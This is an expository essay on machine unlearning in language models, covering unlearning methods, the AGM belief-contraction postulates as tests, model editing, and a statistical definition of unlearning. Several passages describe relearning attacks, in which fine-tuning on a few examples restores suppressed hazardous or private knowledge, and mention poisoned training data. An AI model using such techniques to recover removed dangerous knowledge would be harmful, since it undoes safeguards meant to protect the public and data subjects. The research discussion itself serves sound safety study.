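# What machine unlearning should achieve: belief-revision postulates and the test of relearning

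## What machine unlearning is and how it is done

Machine unlearning is changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer holds certain data or knowledge. People were doing this before it had that name. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) counts the "decremental learning" of Cauwenberghs and Poggio as an early case. More than twenty years ago, they studied how to subtract training examples from a support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier. Most current work concerns large language models, which are neural networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. What such a network learns from its training text is held in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and is not stored as separate entries that could be deleted. This makes it hard to remove a fact and hard to tell whether it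 has been removed. Researchers also disagree about what would count as success.

### What people want removed

Privacy law first motivated research on machine unlearning. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers have commonly read it as covering trained models as well as databases, though Bogen and colleagues point out that this is still unsettled. Copyright later became another motive. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, cite the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training.

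Developers also want to remove knowledge that belongs to no one but could do harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security as a stand-in for such knowledge, to measure how much of it a model has before and after unlearning. Another use, included in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), is to remove poisoned examples, which an attacker has planted in the training set to make the model misbehave. Researchers have also tried using unlearning to stop a model from producing falsehoods.

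These targets differ in kind. A private person's birthday may appear in one or two documents that a developer can find. Knowledge of how to handle a pathogen is spread over thousands of texts, most of them harmless, so Li and colleagues had to assemble their own material from PubMed papers and a crawl of GitHub to try to remove it from a model. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates removing the influence of data from removing a capability, and notes that the material to forget need not come from the model's training text. Barez and colleagues think privacy is the most viable application for this reason. A model that has lost one route to a dangerous chemical may reconstruct it from the ordinary chemistry it keeps.

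### Three models and two sets

The simplest way to remove the influence of data on a model is to delete the data and train again from scratch, because data that a model never saw cannot have shaped its weights. But training a large model costs a great deal, each new run discards the work of the previous one, and, as Bogen and colleagues observe, many thousands of people might ask for deletion. A developer could batch the requests and still face many runs. Some training procedures limit how much retraining a deletion requires, but the developer has to adopt them before training begins, so they don't help with a model that already exists. Most methods for language models therefore adjust the existing weights.

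The original model is the trained model before unlearning, and the unlearned model is what an unlearning method produces from it. The retrained model is trained from scratch without the unwanted data and serves as the reference for a model that never learned that data. The forget set holds the examples or facts to remove, and the retain set holds data on which the model should perform as it did before.

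Suppose the forget set holds just two facts:

- a: "Ana was born in May"
- b: "Ben was born in June"

Ana and Ben have no connection, so neither fact implies the other or counts as evidence for it. The retain set contains other people's birthdays and general knowledge. The original model answers "May" when asked when Ana was born. A retrained model could only guess, and would be right about one time in twelve.

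Researchers run experiments much like this one. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from this dataset. Making the reference model also takes little compute, because the researcher can train an existing language model that has never seen the invented authors on the retain set only, instead of starting from scratch. TOFU is still widely used. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, uses versions of Phi-1.5B and LLaMA-2-7B trained on the full TOFU dataset as its original models.

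### The main methods

All four methods below are forms of fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an already trained model on a smaller set of data. Write π for the probability that the model currently gives to the correct answer. The usual training loss is

−log π, averaged over the examples.

The loss is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the correct answer and grows without limit as π, the probability it gives that answer, approaches zero. Each training step computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Maini and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B about the invented authors in five passes through the TOFU data, which raised its score for overlap with the correct answers from 0.36 to 0.98.

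Gradient ascent runs this procedure backwards on the forget set. It pushes the training loss up, or, what comes to the same thing, minimises

log π, averaged over the forget set.

Gradient ascent is meant to undo the effect of training, but it has no natural stopping point. A retrained model would still give "May" a probability of about one in twelve, while gradient ascent keeps pushing the probability below that, because log π has no lower bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tracked a model through this process on TOFU, with 5% of the authors to forget. The model briefly became more like the retrained model, then less like it. Its general usefulness quickly dropped to zero, and it ended up producing gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. Using a simple classifier, they show that it happens because an example the model has already forgotten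 keeps changing the weights about as much as before.

Gradient difference adds a counterweight. It minimises

(log π, averaged over the forget set) − (log π, averaged over the retain set),

so that the same steps which make "May" less likely for Ana also keep everyone else's birthday likely. Maini and colleagues found that methods with access to retain data did better than those without it. The protection is uneven, though. When they used gradient difference to make Llama-2-7B forget 5% of the authors, its score on the invented authors it was supposed to keep dropped sharply along with the rest. Its score on real authors dropped less, and general knowledge hardly moved. The damage was worst closest to the target.

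Negative preference optimization, or NPO, deals with the runaway climb directly. Zhang and colleagues took a method that trains models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one not, and kept only the half with the unwanted answer. With π₀ for the probability that the original model gave to the correct answer, NPO minimises

(2/β) · log(1 + (π/π₀)^β), averaged over the forget set,

where β is a positive number that the researcher chooses. This loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, which is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, the weight is down to about 0.02 by the time "May" is a hundred times less likely than it was, so Ana's birthday then nearly stops pulling on the network. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the slide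 towards collapse is exponentially slower than under gradient ascent. On TOFU they report reasonable results when forgetting half of the data, where earlier methods already struggled with a tenth.

Representation misdirection, or RMU, leaves the answer probabilities alone and works inside the network, a contrast that *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) also draws between it and NPO. A text passes through the network layer by layer, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation. Write h(x) for the representation of a text x at some chosen layer, and h₀(x) for its representation in a frozen copy of the original model. RMU, as Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, set it out, minimises

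‖h(x) − c·u‖², averaged over the forget set, + α · ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖², averaged over the retain set.

Here u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets how much weight the retain set gets. The first term moves the representations of all texts on the forbidden subject towards the same meaningless point, which leaves the later layers without useful information. The second term keeps the representations of all other texts where they were. Dang and colleagues argue that moving the forbidden texts in this way lowers the network's confidence in its next token, and that this lower confidence causes its wrong or nonsensical answers.

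Li and colleagues tested CUT, a close relative of RMU that pushes a model's activations along a direction computed from the difference between prompts about a novice and prompts about an expert. CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but scores on the virology and computer security parts of that test fell heavily, so CUT impaired more than it was meant to.

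There are many more methods, and no settled way to rank them. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which calls the field fragmented, compares eight methods on ten metrics. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the definition of unlearning among the unsolved problems.

### Suppression and removal

All four methods can stop a model from answering "May". This is suppression if the model's weights still carry the knowledge, and removal if they no longer do. The two can look identical from the outside, because someone who asks when Ana was born gets no useful answer in either case.

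Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by whether they are meant to remove knowledge or suppress it. They count gradient ascent and NPO as removal. They count RMU as suppression, along with training a model to say "I don't know" and using prompts and filters that don't change the weights. But they also cite findings that many methods meant for removal may only suppress knowledge in practice.

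How to classify RMU is also debatable. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the answers to their questions from the internal representations of a model treated with CUT. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that the method does more than hide the knowledge. This is a fair point, but CUT alters the weights of only three layers, so whatever the other layers contributed is still there. A probe's failure to recover a fact from a scrambled representation also does not show that the weights have lost it.

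A relearning attack fine-tunes an unlearned model on a small amount of data, the relearn set, to test whether the unlearned knowledge returns. In the running example, an attacker might fine-tune the model on a alone and then ask it when Ben was born. Barez and colleagues list several studies in which fine-tuning on a few examples brought unlearned knowledge back.

How much this matters depends on who has access to the weights. If a company keeps its model on its own servers and serves it through an interface, users see only text and perhaps token probabilities. Suppression may then be enough, if it holds up against every prompt a determined user will try. The company can also serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted researchers, which Li and colleagues recommend for knowledge that defenders need as much as attackers do. The protection weakens once the company lets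 customers fine-tune the model through the interface, because a customer can then run a relearning attack without seeing the weights.

If a model's weights are public, unlearning would have to remove the knowledge rather than block access to it, because anyone can fine-tune the model, inspect its representations or strip out a filter. The knowledge may also resurface without an attacker. Liu and colleagues cite an unlearned model that began reproducing copyrighted text again after quantization, the routine step of storing weights at lower precision to save memory.

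If a statute requires a company to delete training data, Bogen and colleagues expect that suppression would probably not satisfy it, however well the company guards its interface. They use "removal" narrowly, to mean eliminating the influence of particular training data, typically by retraining. They warn that even removal does not guarantee that a model will not reveal the information. A model that never saw somebody's medical records might still infer that person's health from what it learned about similar people and a few details in the prompt.

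Suppose one of these methods has produced a model that no longer gives Ana's or Ben's birthday. We can judge it in three ways. The first is to check whether the change from the original model meets the postulates of belief revision, which logicians and philosophers have drawn up as conditions that any rational way of giving up a belief should meet. The second is to check whether the model behaves as the retrained model would, which is how Zhang and colleagues define the goal of unlearning in the NPO paper. The third is to check whether the birthdays stay forgotten after someone fine-tunes the model on a little data. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *SoK*, object to judging a model only by its present state and would also look at how easily it relearns.

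## Unlearning as belief contraction

A developer who wants a model to forget Ana's birthday wants it to lose that one belief and as little else as possible. Philosophers and logicians have worked on this problem since the 1970s. Most start from AGM, a theory named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied how legal codes change. Removing a belief resembles repealing a law. If two other provisions together have the same effect as the repealed one, the repeal achieves nothing until one of them is repealed too.

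A forget set and a retain set do not capture logical connections between facts. Suppose the model also encodes that Ana and Carla were born in the same month, and that Carla was born in May. A developer could reasonably put both facts in the retain set, yet together they imply that Ana was born in May. AGM accounts for such connections. It also compares the unlearned model with the original, which the developer already has, so no retrained model is needed.

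The target of unlearning also doesn't have to be a piece of training data. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs’ Reasoning*, try to improve a model's reasoning by identifying the false propositions it relies on and suppressing them with gradient ascent. A false belief may not come from any particular document, in which case it is unclear what data to leave out when retraining the model.

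### Belief sets, expansion and contraction

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as sentences in a formal language. Write ¬p for "not p", p∧q for "p and q", p∨q for "p or q", p→q for "if p then q" and p↔q for "p if and only if q". For any set A of sentences, Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows logically from A. The operator Cn meets three conditions:

- A ⊆ Cn(A): every sentence in A follows from A.
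- If A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B): extra premises never remove a conclusion.
- Cn(Cn(A)) = Cn(A): drawing conclusions a second time adds nothing new.

A belief set is a set K that contains all its consequences, so K = Cn(K). No person has such a set of beliefs, because nobody draws every conclusion. The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not she has thought of it.

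A model that has learned a (Ana's birthday) and b (Ben's birthday) has the belief set K = Cn({a, b}), which contains a and b but also a∨b, a→b and a↔b. The last two are in K even though the birthdays are unrelated. In this logic, a→b only rules out that a is true and b false, so it follows from b.

Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing:

K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).

Contraction, written K÷p, gives up p. Revision, written K∗p, adds p and removes whatever contradicts it, and AGM builds it out of the other two operations:

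K∗p = (K÷¬p)+p.

To revise its beliefs to include p, the agent first gives up ¬p and then adds p. Correcting a fact in a model corresponds to both steps, and unlearning a fact corresponds only to the first, which is contraction. After giving up a belief a, the agent believes neither a nor ¬a.

Expansion has only one result, but contraction usually has several. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, adapt an example in which someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú and that the two are compatriots. It follows that Massaguassú is in Portugal. If she learns that it is in Brazil, she has to give up at least one of the three beliefs, and logic does not determine which.

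### The six postulates

AGM sets conditions that every acceptable answer in such cases must meet, rather than picking a single right one. Six of these conditions are basic. In the table, Cn(∅) is the set of logical truths, which follow from no premises.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K÷p = Cn(K÷p) | The result is a belief set: it contains everything that follows from it. |
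| Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ Cn(K÷p) | The result does not imply p, unless p is a logical truth. |
| Inclusion | K÷p ⊆ K | Contraction adds no beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ Cn(K), then K÷p = K | If the agent did not believe p, nothing changes. |
| Extensionality | If p↔q ∈ Cn(∅), then K÷p = K÷q | Giving up either of two logically equivalent sentences has the same result. |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K÷p)+p | Adding p back restores every original belief. |

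Recovery is the most disputed of the six postulates, but it is the only one that rules out an agent who, whenever she has to give up a belief, gives up all her beliefs except the logical truths. She meets the other five. She fails Recovery because adding a to what is left restores Ana's birthday but not Ben's. In machine unlearning, she corresponds to a model that now outputs only gibberish. It no longer gives Ana's birthday, but only because it has lost all its knowledge. Without Recovery, or something in its place, that model would satisfy the postulates.

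The six postulates also correspond to a procedure, called partial meet contraction. To contract K by p, the agent first finds the remainders, which are the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. A subset is largest in this sense if adding any other sentence from K would bring p back. A selection function, γ, then picks the remainders most worth keeping, and the agent keeps the sentences that all the picked remainders share:

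K÷p = ⋂ γ(K⊥p),

where K⊥p is the set of remainders. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation on a belief set meets all six postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction. Anyone who accepts the postulates therefore accepts this procedure, and can disagree with others who accept them only about which remainders to pick.

### Giving up Ana's birthday

Suppose an agent's belief set is K = Cn({a, b}) and the agent contracts it by a. The two basic sentences allow four possible cases, and K leaves open only the one in which both are true. To stop believing a, the agent has to admit at least one of the two cases in which a is false. In one of these b is true (Ben was born in June), and in the other b is false. Admitting just one gives a remainder, because no smaller change would remove a. Admitting both gives the intersection of the two remainders.

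| Case the agent now admits | Result | What it keeps, besides logical truths |
|---|---|---|
| a false, b true | Cn({b}) | b, a∨b, a→b |
| a false, b false | Cn({a↔b}) | a↔b, a→b, b→a |
| both of these | Cn({a→b}) | a→b |

The developer wants Cn({b}), which removes Ana's birthday and keeps Ben's. Cn({a↔b}) removes both birthdays and keeps only the claim that a and b are either both true or both false. This is a worse result, since the agent believed a↔b only because she believed a and b. She cannot keep both b and a↔b, because together they imply a. Yet the two remainders are equally large, and the six postulates don't favour either.

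Logicians call the operation maxichoice contraction if the selection function always picks a single remainder, and full meet contraction if it always picks them all. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, gives a formula for full meet contraction that makes the last row easy to check. If p is in K, contracting K by p gives K ∩ Cn(¬p), and the sentences that follow both from a∧b and from ¬a are exactly those that follow from a→b. Full meet contraction meets every postulate, but the agent loses Ben's birthday, which she had no reason to give up. Adding a back to any of the three results restores K.

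Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, which he called their entrenchment, and giving up the least entrenched first. Under his rule, the agent giving up a keeps another belief q if a∨q is more entrenched than a. She therefore keeps b if a∨b is more entrenched than a, and keeps a↔b if a∨¬b is. Since a∨b and a∨¬b together imply a, his conditions on the ranking do not allow both to be more entrenched than a, so she has to decide whether b or a↔b matters more. In machine unlearning, developers seem to make this choice through the retain set, though this is an inference from how they use it. A developer who puts Ben's birthday in the retain set has in effect picked Cn({b}).

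The postulates also leave open what happens to beliefs that follow from a. The original model's beliefs presumably include that Ana was born in the first half of the year, since that follows from her being born in May. Success only requires that the remaining beliefs not imply a. "Ana was born in the first half of the year" does not imply a, so the agent can meet all six postulates whether it keeps or drops that belief. A developer who cares about Ana's privacy would want it removed, because it raises the chance of guessing her birth month from one in twelve to one in six.

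If the forget set contains both birthdays, contracting by a∧b is not enough, because the agent can stop believing the conjunction by giving up only one of the two facts. She could instead give up a first and then b. If the first step leaves her with Cn({b}), the second leaves her with Cn({a∨b}), Cn({a→b}) or only logical truths, depending on what she selects. If she keeps a∨b, she no longer knows either birthday but still knows that at least one of the two statements is true. The postulates allow this, and they place few limits on how one contraction should affect the next. Aravanis describes later work, beginning with Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, that adds postulates for sequences of changes. A company that receives deletion requests one at a time would need something like these.

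### Turning the postulates into tests

No published benchmark appears to apply the full set of contraction postulates to unlearned weights. The tests below are therefore inferred from the postulates, and the experiments mentioned with them were run for other purposes.

A test first needs a way to tell what a model believes. Aravanis defines this exactly for very simple networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Each input stands for a basic sentence, and the belief set contains every sentence that is true under all the input combinations for which the network outputs 1. He trained one such network to output 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1. At first it output 1 for every combination, so its belief set held only logical truths. By the end of training, its belief set was the intended rule.

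In earlier work he also showed that every training update of such a network amounts to a full meet revision followed by a full meet contraction. This result does not rule out any update, because those two operations in sequence can turn any belief set into any other.

We cannot write down a truth table for a language model, so we say instead that it believes a statement if it affirms the statement with high probability however we ask. This criterion is rough, but it is enough to test Inclusion, Vacuity and Extensionality.

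**Inclusion** rules out new beliefs. Suppose the original model gave Ana's birth month as May. The unlearned model fails if it consistently gives March, but passes if it answers that it doesn't know. The test has to separate beliefs from guesses, because a model required to name a month will name one even if it has no belief about it. One could ask the question many times in several wordings, and count a wrong month as a new belief only if it keeps recurring.

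Unlearning can also fail, less obviously, by suppressing an answer too much. If it lowers the probability of "May" to one in ten thousand, far below chance, the model has in effect come to believe that she was not born in May. An attacker could also find the right answer by looking for the month with an unusually low probability. Gradient ascent pushes towards this result because it has no natural stopping point.

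Unlearned models do seem to make things up. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports that current unlearned models sometimes give invented or inconsistent answers to questions about the forget set. Its remedy, ReVa, trains the internal representations of an RMU-treated model towards a direction associated with refusing to answer. The model then declines more of these questions, most noticeably after two rounds of conversation. This is an improvement under Inclusion.

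*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that false answers about forgotten people are acceptable, because a model retrained only on the retain set may also produce them. On this view, the fault lies with the original fine-tuning, which taught the model to answer confidently whether or not it had learned the answer. So a model that says "March" can pass a comparison with the retrained model and still fail Inclusion. Inclusion seems the better guide when a chatbot now gets a real person's birthday wrong. Some philosophers question it, however, because people usually stop believing something when they have learned something else, which they should then be free to believe.

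**Vacuity** requires that a request to forget something the model never knew leave the model unchanged. Such requests are bound to arise, because someone who asks a company to delete her data usually can't tell whether the model learned any of it. A researcher could test for Vacuity by inventing people after the model's training has ended, running an unlearning method on their birthdays, and comparing the resulting model with the original on everything else.

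The usual unlearning methods have no safeguard against altering a model that doesn't know the fact it is supposed to forget. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. If the answer is a single token with probability π, the gradient of log π with respect to that token's score is 1 − π. This is 0.02 for a birthday that the model gives with probability 0.98, and about 0.92 for one that it could only guess. Gradient ascent therefore begins by pushing harder on the score for the fact the model doesn't know. NPO does not correct for this, because its extra weight is 1 at the first step regardless of what the model knew. RMU also pushes the representations of all texts in the forget set, whether or not the model has learned anything from them. How much damage this does in practice is an open question.

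**Extensionality** requires equivalent requests to have the same result. "Ana was born in May" and "May is the month of Ana's birth" would both be written as *a* in the formal language, so a developer should get the same model whichever sentence she puts in the forget set. She can test this directly by running the method once with each wording and comparing the two models.

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) suggests that many methods would fail it. Developers usually train a model to forget knowledge in one form, such as questions and answers, and the same knowledge in other forms remains largely intact. For instance, the answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter that never appeared as an answer in the training text. This is first a failure of Success, since the model still has the fact. But if each request mainly removes its own wording, then requests that word the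 same fact differently must also produce different models.

How a model learned a fact also affects how well it unlearns it. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on a single description of each fact with models fine-tuned on several paraphrases. The comparison covers four combinations of dataset and model, two unlearning algorithms, and three choices of unlearning data. Unlearning was consistently more effective in the models that had seen paraphrases. In AGM, the result of a contraction depends only on K, p and the agent's preferences among remainders, not on the words in which the agent first heard p. With LLMs, however, two models that give the same answers may respond differently to the same unlearning request, so a list of what a model affirms may not be enough to predict what unlearning will do to it.

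Closure, Success and Recovery are harder to translate, because it is unclear whether a network can or should meet them.

The computation required is another obstacle to following AGM exactly. Almeida and Casals note that AGM's revision operations are co-NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm can carry them out efficiently in the worst case. Nobody can therefore compute the ideal contraction of everything a language model believes, but checking a sample of its answers against a postulate takes much less computation.

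### Model editing as belief revision

The closest thing to such a test concerns model editing, in which a developer replaces one fact in a model with another. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that model editing is belief revision. An editing method typically takes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" and trains the model to continue it with "London" instead of "Seattle". Researchers also want the edited model to stay logically consistent, change its answers to related questions and keep its answers to unrelated ones. Belief revision has the same aims, so editing faces the same difficulties. Hase and colleagues list twelve, of which three matter most for unlearning.

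When one belief changes, it is often unclear which others should change with it. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both something else. Hase and colleagues add that denials of true facts often have this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he might live in many other places, and there is little reason to prefer one.

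Edits also come without context, since an editing method receives only the prompt and the new answer. A person told that the Space Needle is in London would ask who said so and might not believe it. Hase and colleagues point out that a model should sometimes resist a change. One of their examples is fine-tuning that aims to recover undesirable knowledge, which is what a relearning attack does.

The third difficulty is that a model can express uncertainty in two ways. Asked for Beyoncé's latest album, it might answer "Cowboy Carter" with probability 0.8, or it might answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure" with probability 1. An edit that changes the probability of an answer may not change the confidence the model states, and no one knows which better reflects what the model believes.

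Some of the other difficulties are more basic, since a language model may not have beliefs at all. It may only imitate the many people who wrote its training text, in which case it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. Or it may be more like a database, whose owner is responsible for keeping it consistent. Even if it has beliefs, nothing in ordinary training teaches it to revise them sensibly, so there is little reason to expect a few steps of fine-tuning to do so. Hase and colleagues take these doubts seriously but still think editing is worth pursuing, because developers need some control over what models believe.

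To measure how far editing falls short, they built an artificial world in which the right answer is known. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and made some properties depend on others. For instance, where a person studied affects their likely occupation, and place of birth affects citizenship. They then generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences covering 100,000 true facts, and trained a small language model with 83 million parameters on them from scratch. It memorised more than 90% of the facts.

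For comparison they used an ideal Bayesian agent, one that holds beliefs in degrees and updates them by the rules of probability. AGM has only full belief, so it has no way to express that a degree in architecture makes someone likely, but not certain, to be an architect. The Bayesian agent starts with a count of one for every possible answer and adds one each time it reads a sentence giving that answer. Its probability for an answer is that answer's count divided by the total. Applied to Ana and the twelve months, after n sentences saying May and none naming another month, this gives

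P(May) = (1 + n) / (12 + n).

With n = 0 the probability is one in twelve, and it takes 208 sentences to reach 0.95. When one property depends on another, the agent averages over what it does not know. To find the probability that someone is an architect, it takes each place they might have studied, multiplies the chance that they studied there by the share of architects among that place's students, and adds up the results.

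Hase and colleagues then made 5,000 edits. The Bayesian agent treated each edit as new evidence, with either the weight of 1,000 sentences or just enough weight to bring the edited statement's probability to 0.95. They edited the language model with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights. They scored the language model's answer as correct if it agreed with the Bayesian agent's.

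| Question | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% | 100% |
| A related property of the same subject | 93% | 76% |
| The edited property, for another subject | 92% | 91% |
| The related property, for another subject | 92% | 92% |
| The related property, where the edit should change the answer | 97% | 1% |

The edits changed their targets and left other subjects almost unaffected. But where an edit should also have changed a related answer, the model almost never gave the new one. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which in this world made her more likely to be a politician than a Hollywood producer. The model accepted the new university but did not infer the change in her likely occupation. It did not even accept the sentence stating that the new fact "is true".

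This evidence comes from a very small model, one editing method and one choice of Bayesian agent, and Hase and colleagues say a larger model might do better. It also concerns replacing a fact, and giving up the old fact is only part of that. The failure still matters for unlearning, because a model that drops where someone studied but keeps the occupation it had associated with that education has kept a trace of the forgotten fact.

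The Bayesian agent also suggests what successful unlearning would be, although Hase and colleagues did not run this experiment. The agent could subtract the counts that came from the forget set. With all 208 sentences about Ana removed, its probability for May would return to one in twelve, as if it had never read them. For an agent this simple, giving up a belief is equivalent to never having acquired it, but a neural network keeps no counts to subtract.

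### Unlearning as letting go

Peter Hase applied these ideas to unlearning in a 2025 talk at a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In *Beyond Retain and Forget Sets*, he describes belief revision as letting go of old beliefs and adopting new ones, and unlearning as the case in which one only lets go. He replaces AGM's perfect logician with an agent of limited rationality, and says that how such an agent should revise its beliefs is still an open problem. He says unlearning should lower a model's confidence in a claim to "a state of appropriate uncertainty", which differs from making the right answer as improbable as possible. For Ana's birthday, this would presumably mean giving the right answer a probability of one in twelve.

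Hase's main complaint is about scope. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2020. The model's answers to related questions might also need to change, such as how many men have held the office or who was deputy prime minister that year. Hase thinks that some of these ripple effects are desirable, but that which ones is highly subjective and cannot be settled by dividing facts into a forget set and a retain set. AGM theory supports this view. Its postulates require the agent to break every line of reasoning that leads to the forgotten fact, but let the agent choose where to break it through the selection function.

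Hase also said that, to his knowledge, papers on unlearning did not deal with ripple effects. Later that year, *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured them for eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using 352,961 multiple-choice questions generated from 584 biosecurity topics and their neighbours in Wikipedia. All eight methods lowered accuracy most on topics close to the target and less on distant ones. The pattern differed between methods but was nearly the same across three other models, which suggests it comes from the method rather than the model.

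But Rinberg and colleagues treat these ripples as side effects and measure closeness by meaning. Hase asks which related beliefs ought to change, and closeness in meaning doesn't determine that. For example, Ben's birthday is very close in meaning to Ana's, but forgetting hers gives no reason to forget his.

Missing context is also a problem in unlearning. One of Hase's examples is training a model on the bare statement "Big Ben is not in London". A model has little reason to accept a plain falsehood with no source, and he cites evidence that models learn surprising claims more slowly. A model that did accept the statement would also violate AGM's Inclusion postulate, because it would have adopted a new, opposite belief instead of only giving up the belief that Big Ben is in London.

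Hase raises the objection to his own approach that unlearning may not be about belief at all, since many people want it to stop private data leaking, withstand attackers or filter a model's outputs. He answers with two quotations. Jang and colleagues, who called their method "knowledge unlearning" in 2022, described their target as specific knowledge represented by sequences of tokens. Zhong and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "changing one fact should cause rippling changes to the model's related beliefs".

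This reply is rather weak. It shows that some researchers already describe their work in terms of knowledge and belief. But someone trying to stop a leak would also target a sequence of tokens, and Zhong and colleagues were writing about changing facts in a model rather than removing them. A publisher who only wants a model to stop reproducing its articles word for word does not need a theory of belief.

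Leaks often happen through inference. If a model retains the facts that Ana and Carla share a birth month and that Carla was born in May, someone can still use it to work out Ana's birth month, even if every sentence stating it has been removed. To prevent this, the developer has to find the beliefs that together imply the secret and decide which to remove. This is belief contraction, whether the motive is privacy, security or accuracy.

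## Unlearning as matching a model never trained on the data

Suppose a developer deletes every document that states Ana's birthday and retrains the model from scratch. The remaining text still says when Carla was born and that Ana shares her birth month, so the retrained model may infer Ana's birth month. If it does, it fails the postulates because it still holds the belief. But it meets the statistical standard of unlearning, which requires an unlearned model to be almost indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted documents. This standard is meant to undo the documents' influence, and they had none on the retrained model.

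There is a strong case for this standard because we can compare two models without deciding what a language model believes, or whether it has beliefs at all, which Hase and colleagues left open.

The standard also determines how much to forget and what to keep. The right probability for May is whatever a retrained model would give it, so pushing it too low is as much an error as leaving it too high. A retrained model writes fluent sentences and can give Ben's birthday, so the unlearned model has to do the same. In AGM, the agent's selection function determines what to keep, whereas here the remaining training data determines it.

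### The definition

Training is partly random. The starting weights and the order of the examples differ from run to run, so training twice on the same data gives two slightly different models. There is no single retrained model to match, and the definition therefore compares probabilities over many runs. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a version that Neel and colleagues published in 2021 and that borrows its form from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. In slightly different notation, a method U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning for a training procedure T if, for every dataset D, every forget set F within D and every set R of possible models,

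Pr[T(D∖F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(T(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ, and

Pr[U(T(D), F, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ.

The symbols mean the following:

- T(D) is the original model. D∖F is the dataset without the forget set, so T(D∖F) is the retrained model.
- U(T(D), F, D) is the unlearned model, which the method makes from the original model, the forget set and the full dataset.
- R is any collection of models, such as all those that give May as Ana's most likely birth month. Pr is the probability that a run ends with a model in R.
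- ε is zero or more and limits the ratio between the two probabilities. If ε = 0, e^ε is 1 and the ratio allows no difference.
- δ is a small allowance, between 0 and 1, for cases in which the ratio goes over the limit.

Let R be the set of models that favour May for Ana. Retrained models can only guess, so suppose that they favour each month equally often, with 8.3% favouring May, and that an unlearning method produces models that favour May in 15% of runs. The ratio is 1.8, so if δ = 0, ε must be at least 0.59, the natural logarithm of 1.8. If ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so δ must be at least 0.15 − 1.105 × 0.083, or about 0.058. If someone thinks a model is equally likely to be retrained or unlearned, finding that it favours May should raise her probability that it is unlearned from 50% to 1.8/2.8, or 64%.

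If the method overshoots and its models never favour May, the left side of the first inequality is 0.083 and the right side is δ, so δ has to be at least 0.083 however large ε is. If the method ruins the model, we can take R to be the set of models that produce only gibberish. Retrained models are almost never in R and the ruined models always are, so δ has to be about 1, which makes the guarantee worthless. AGM needed the Recovery postulate to rule out an agent who gives up everything, but this definition rules her out without an extra condition.

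This standard is hard to check. Failing on a single collection R is enough to show that a method fails, but a method that passes on a thousand collections is still untested on all the others. Each test also needs many models. Maini and colleagues describe a proposal for a 2023 machine-learning competition that involved training and unlearning more than 500 copies of a model, which nobody could afford for a large language model. Even 500 copies would probably miss something that happens in one run out of a thousand. Some methods come with a mathematical proof instead, but Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, note that these methods take too much computation for modern language models.

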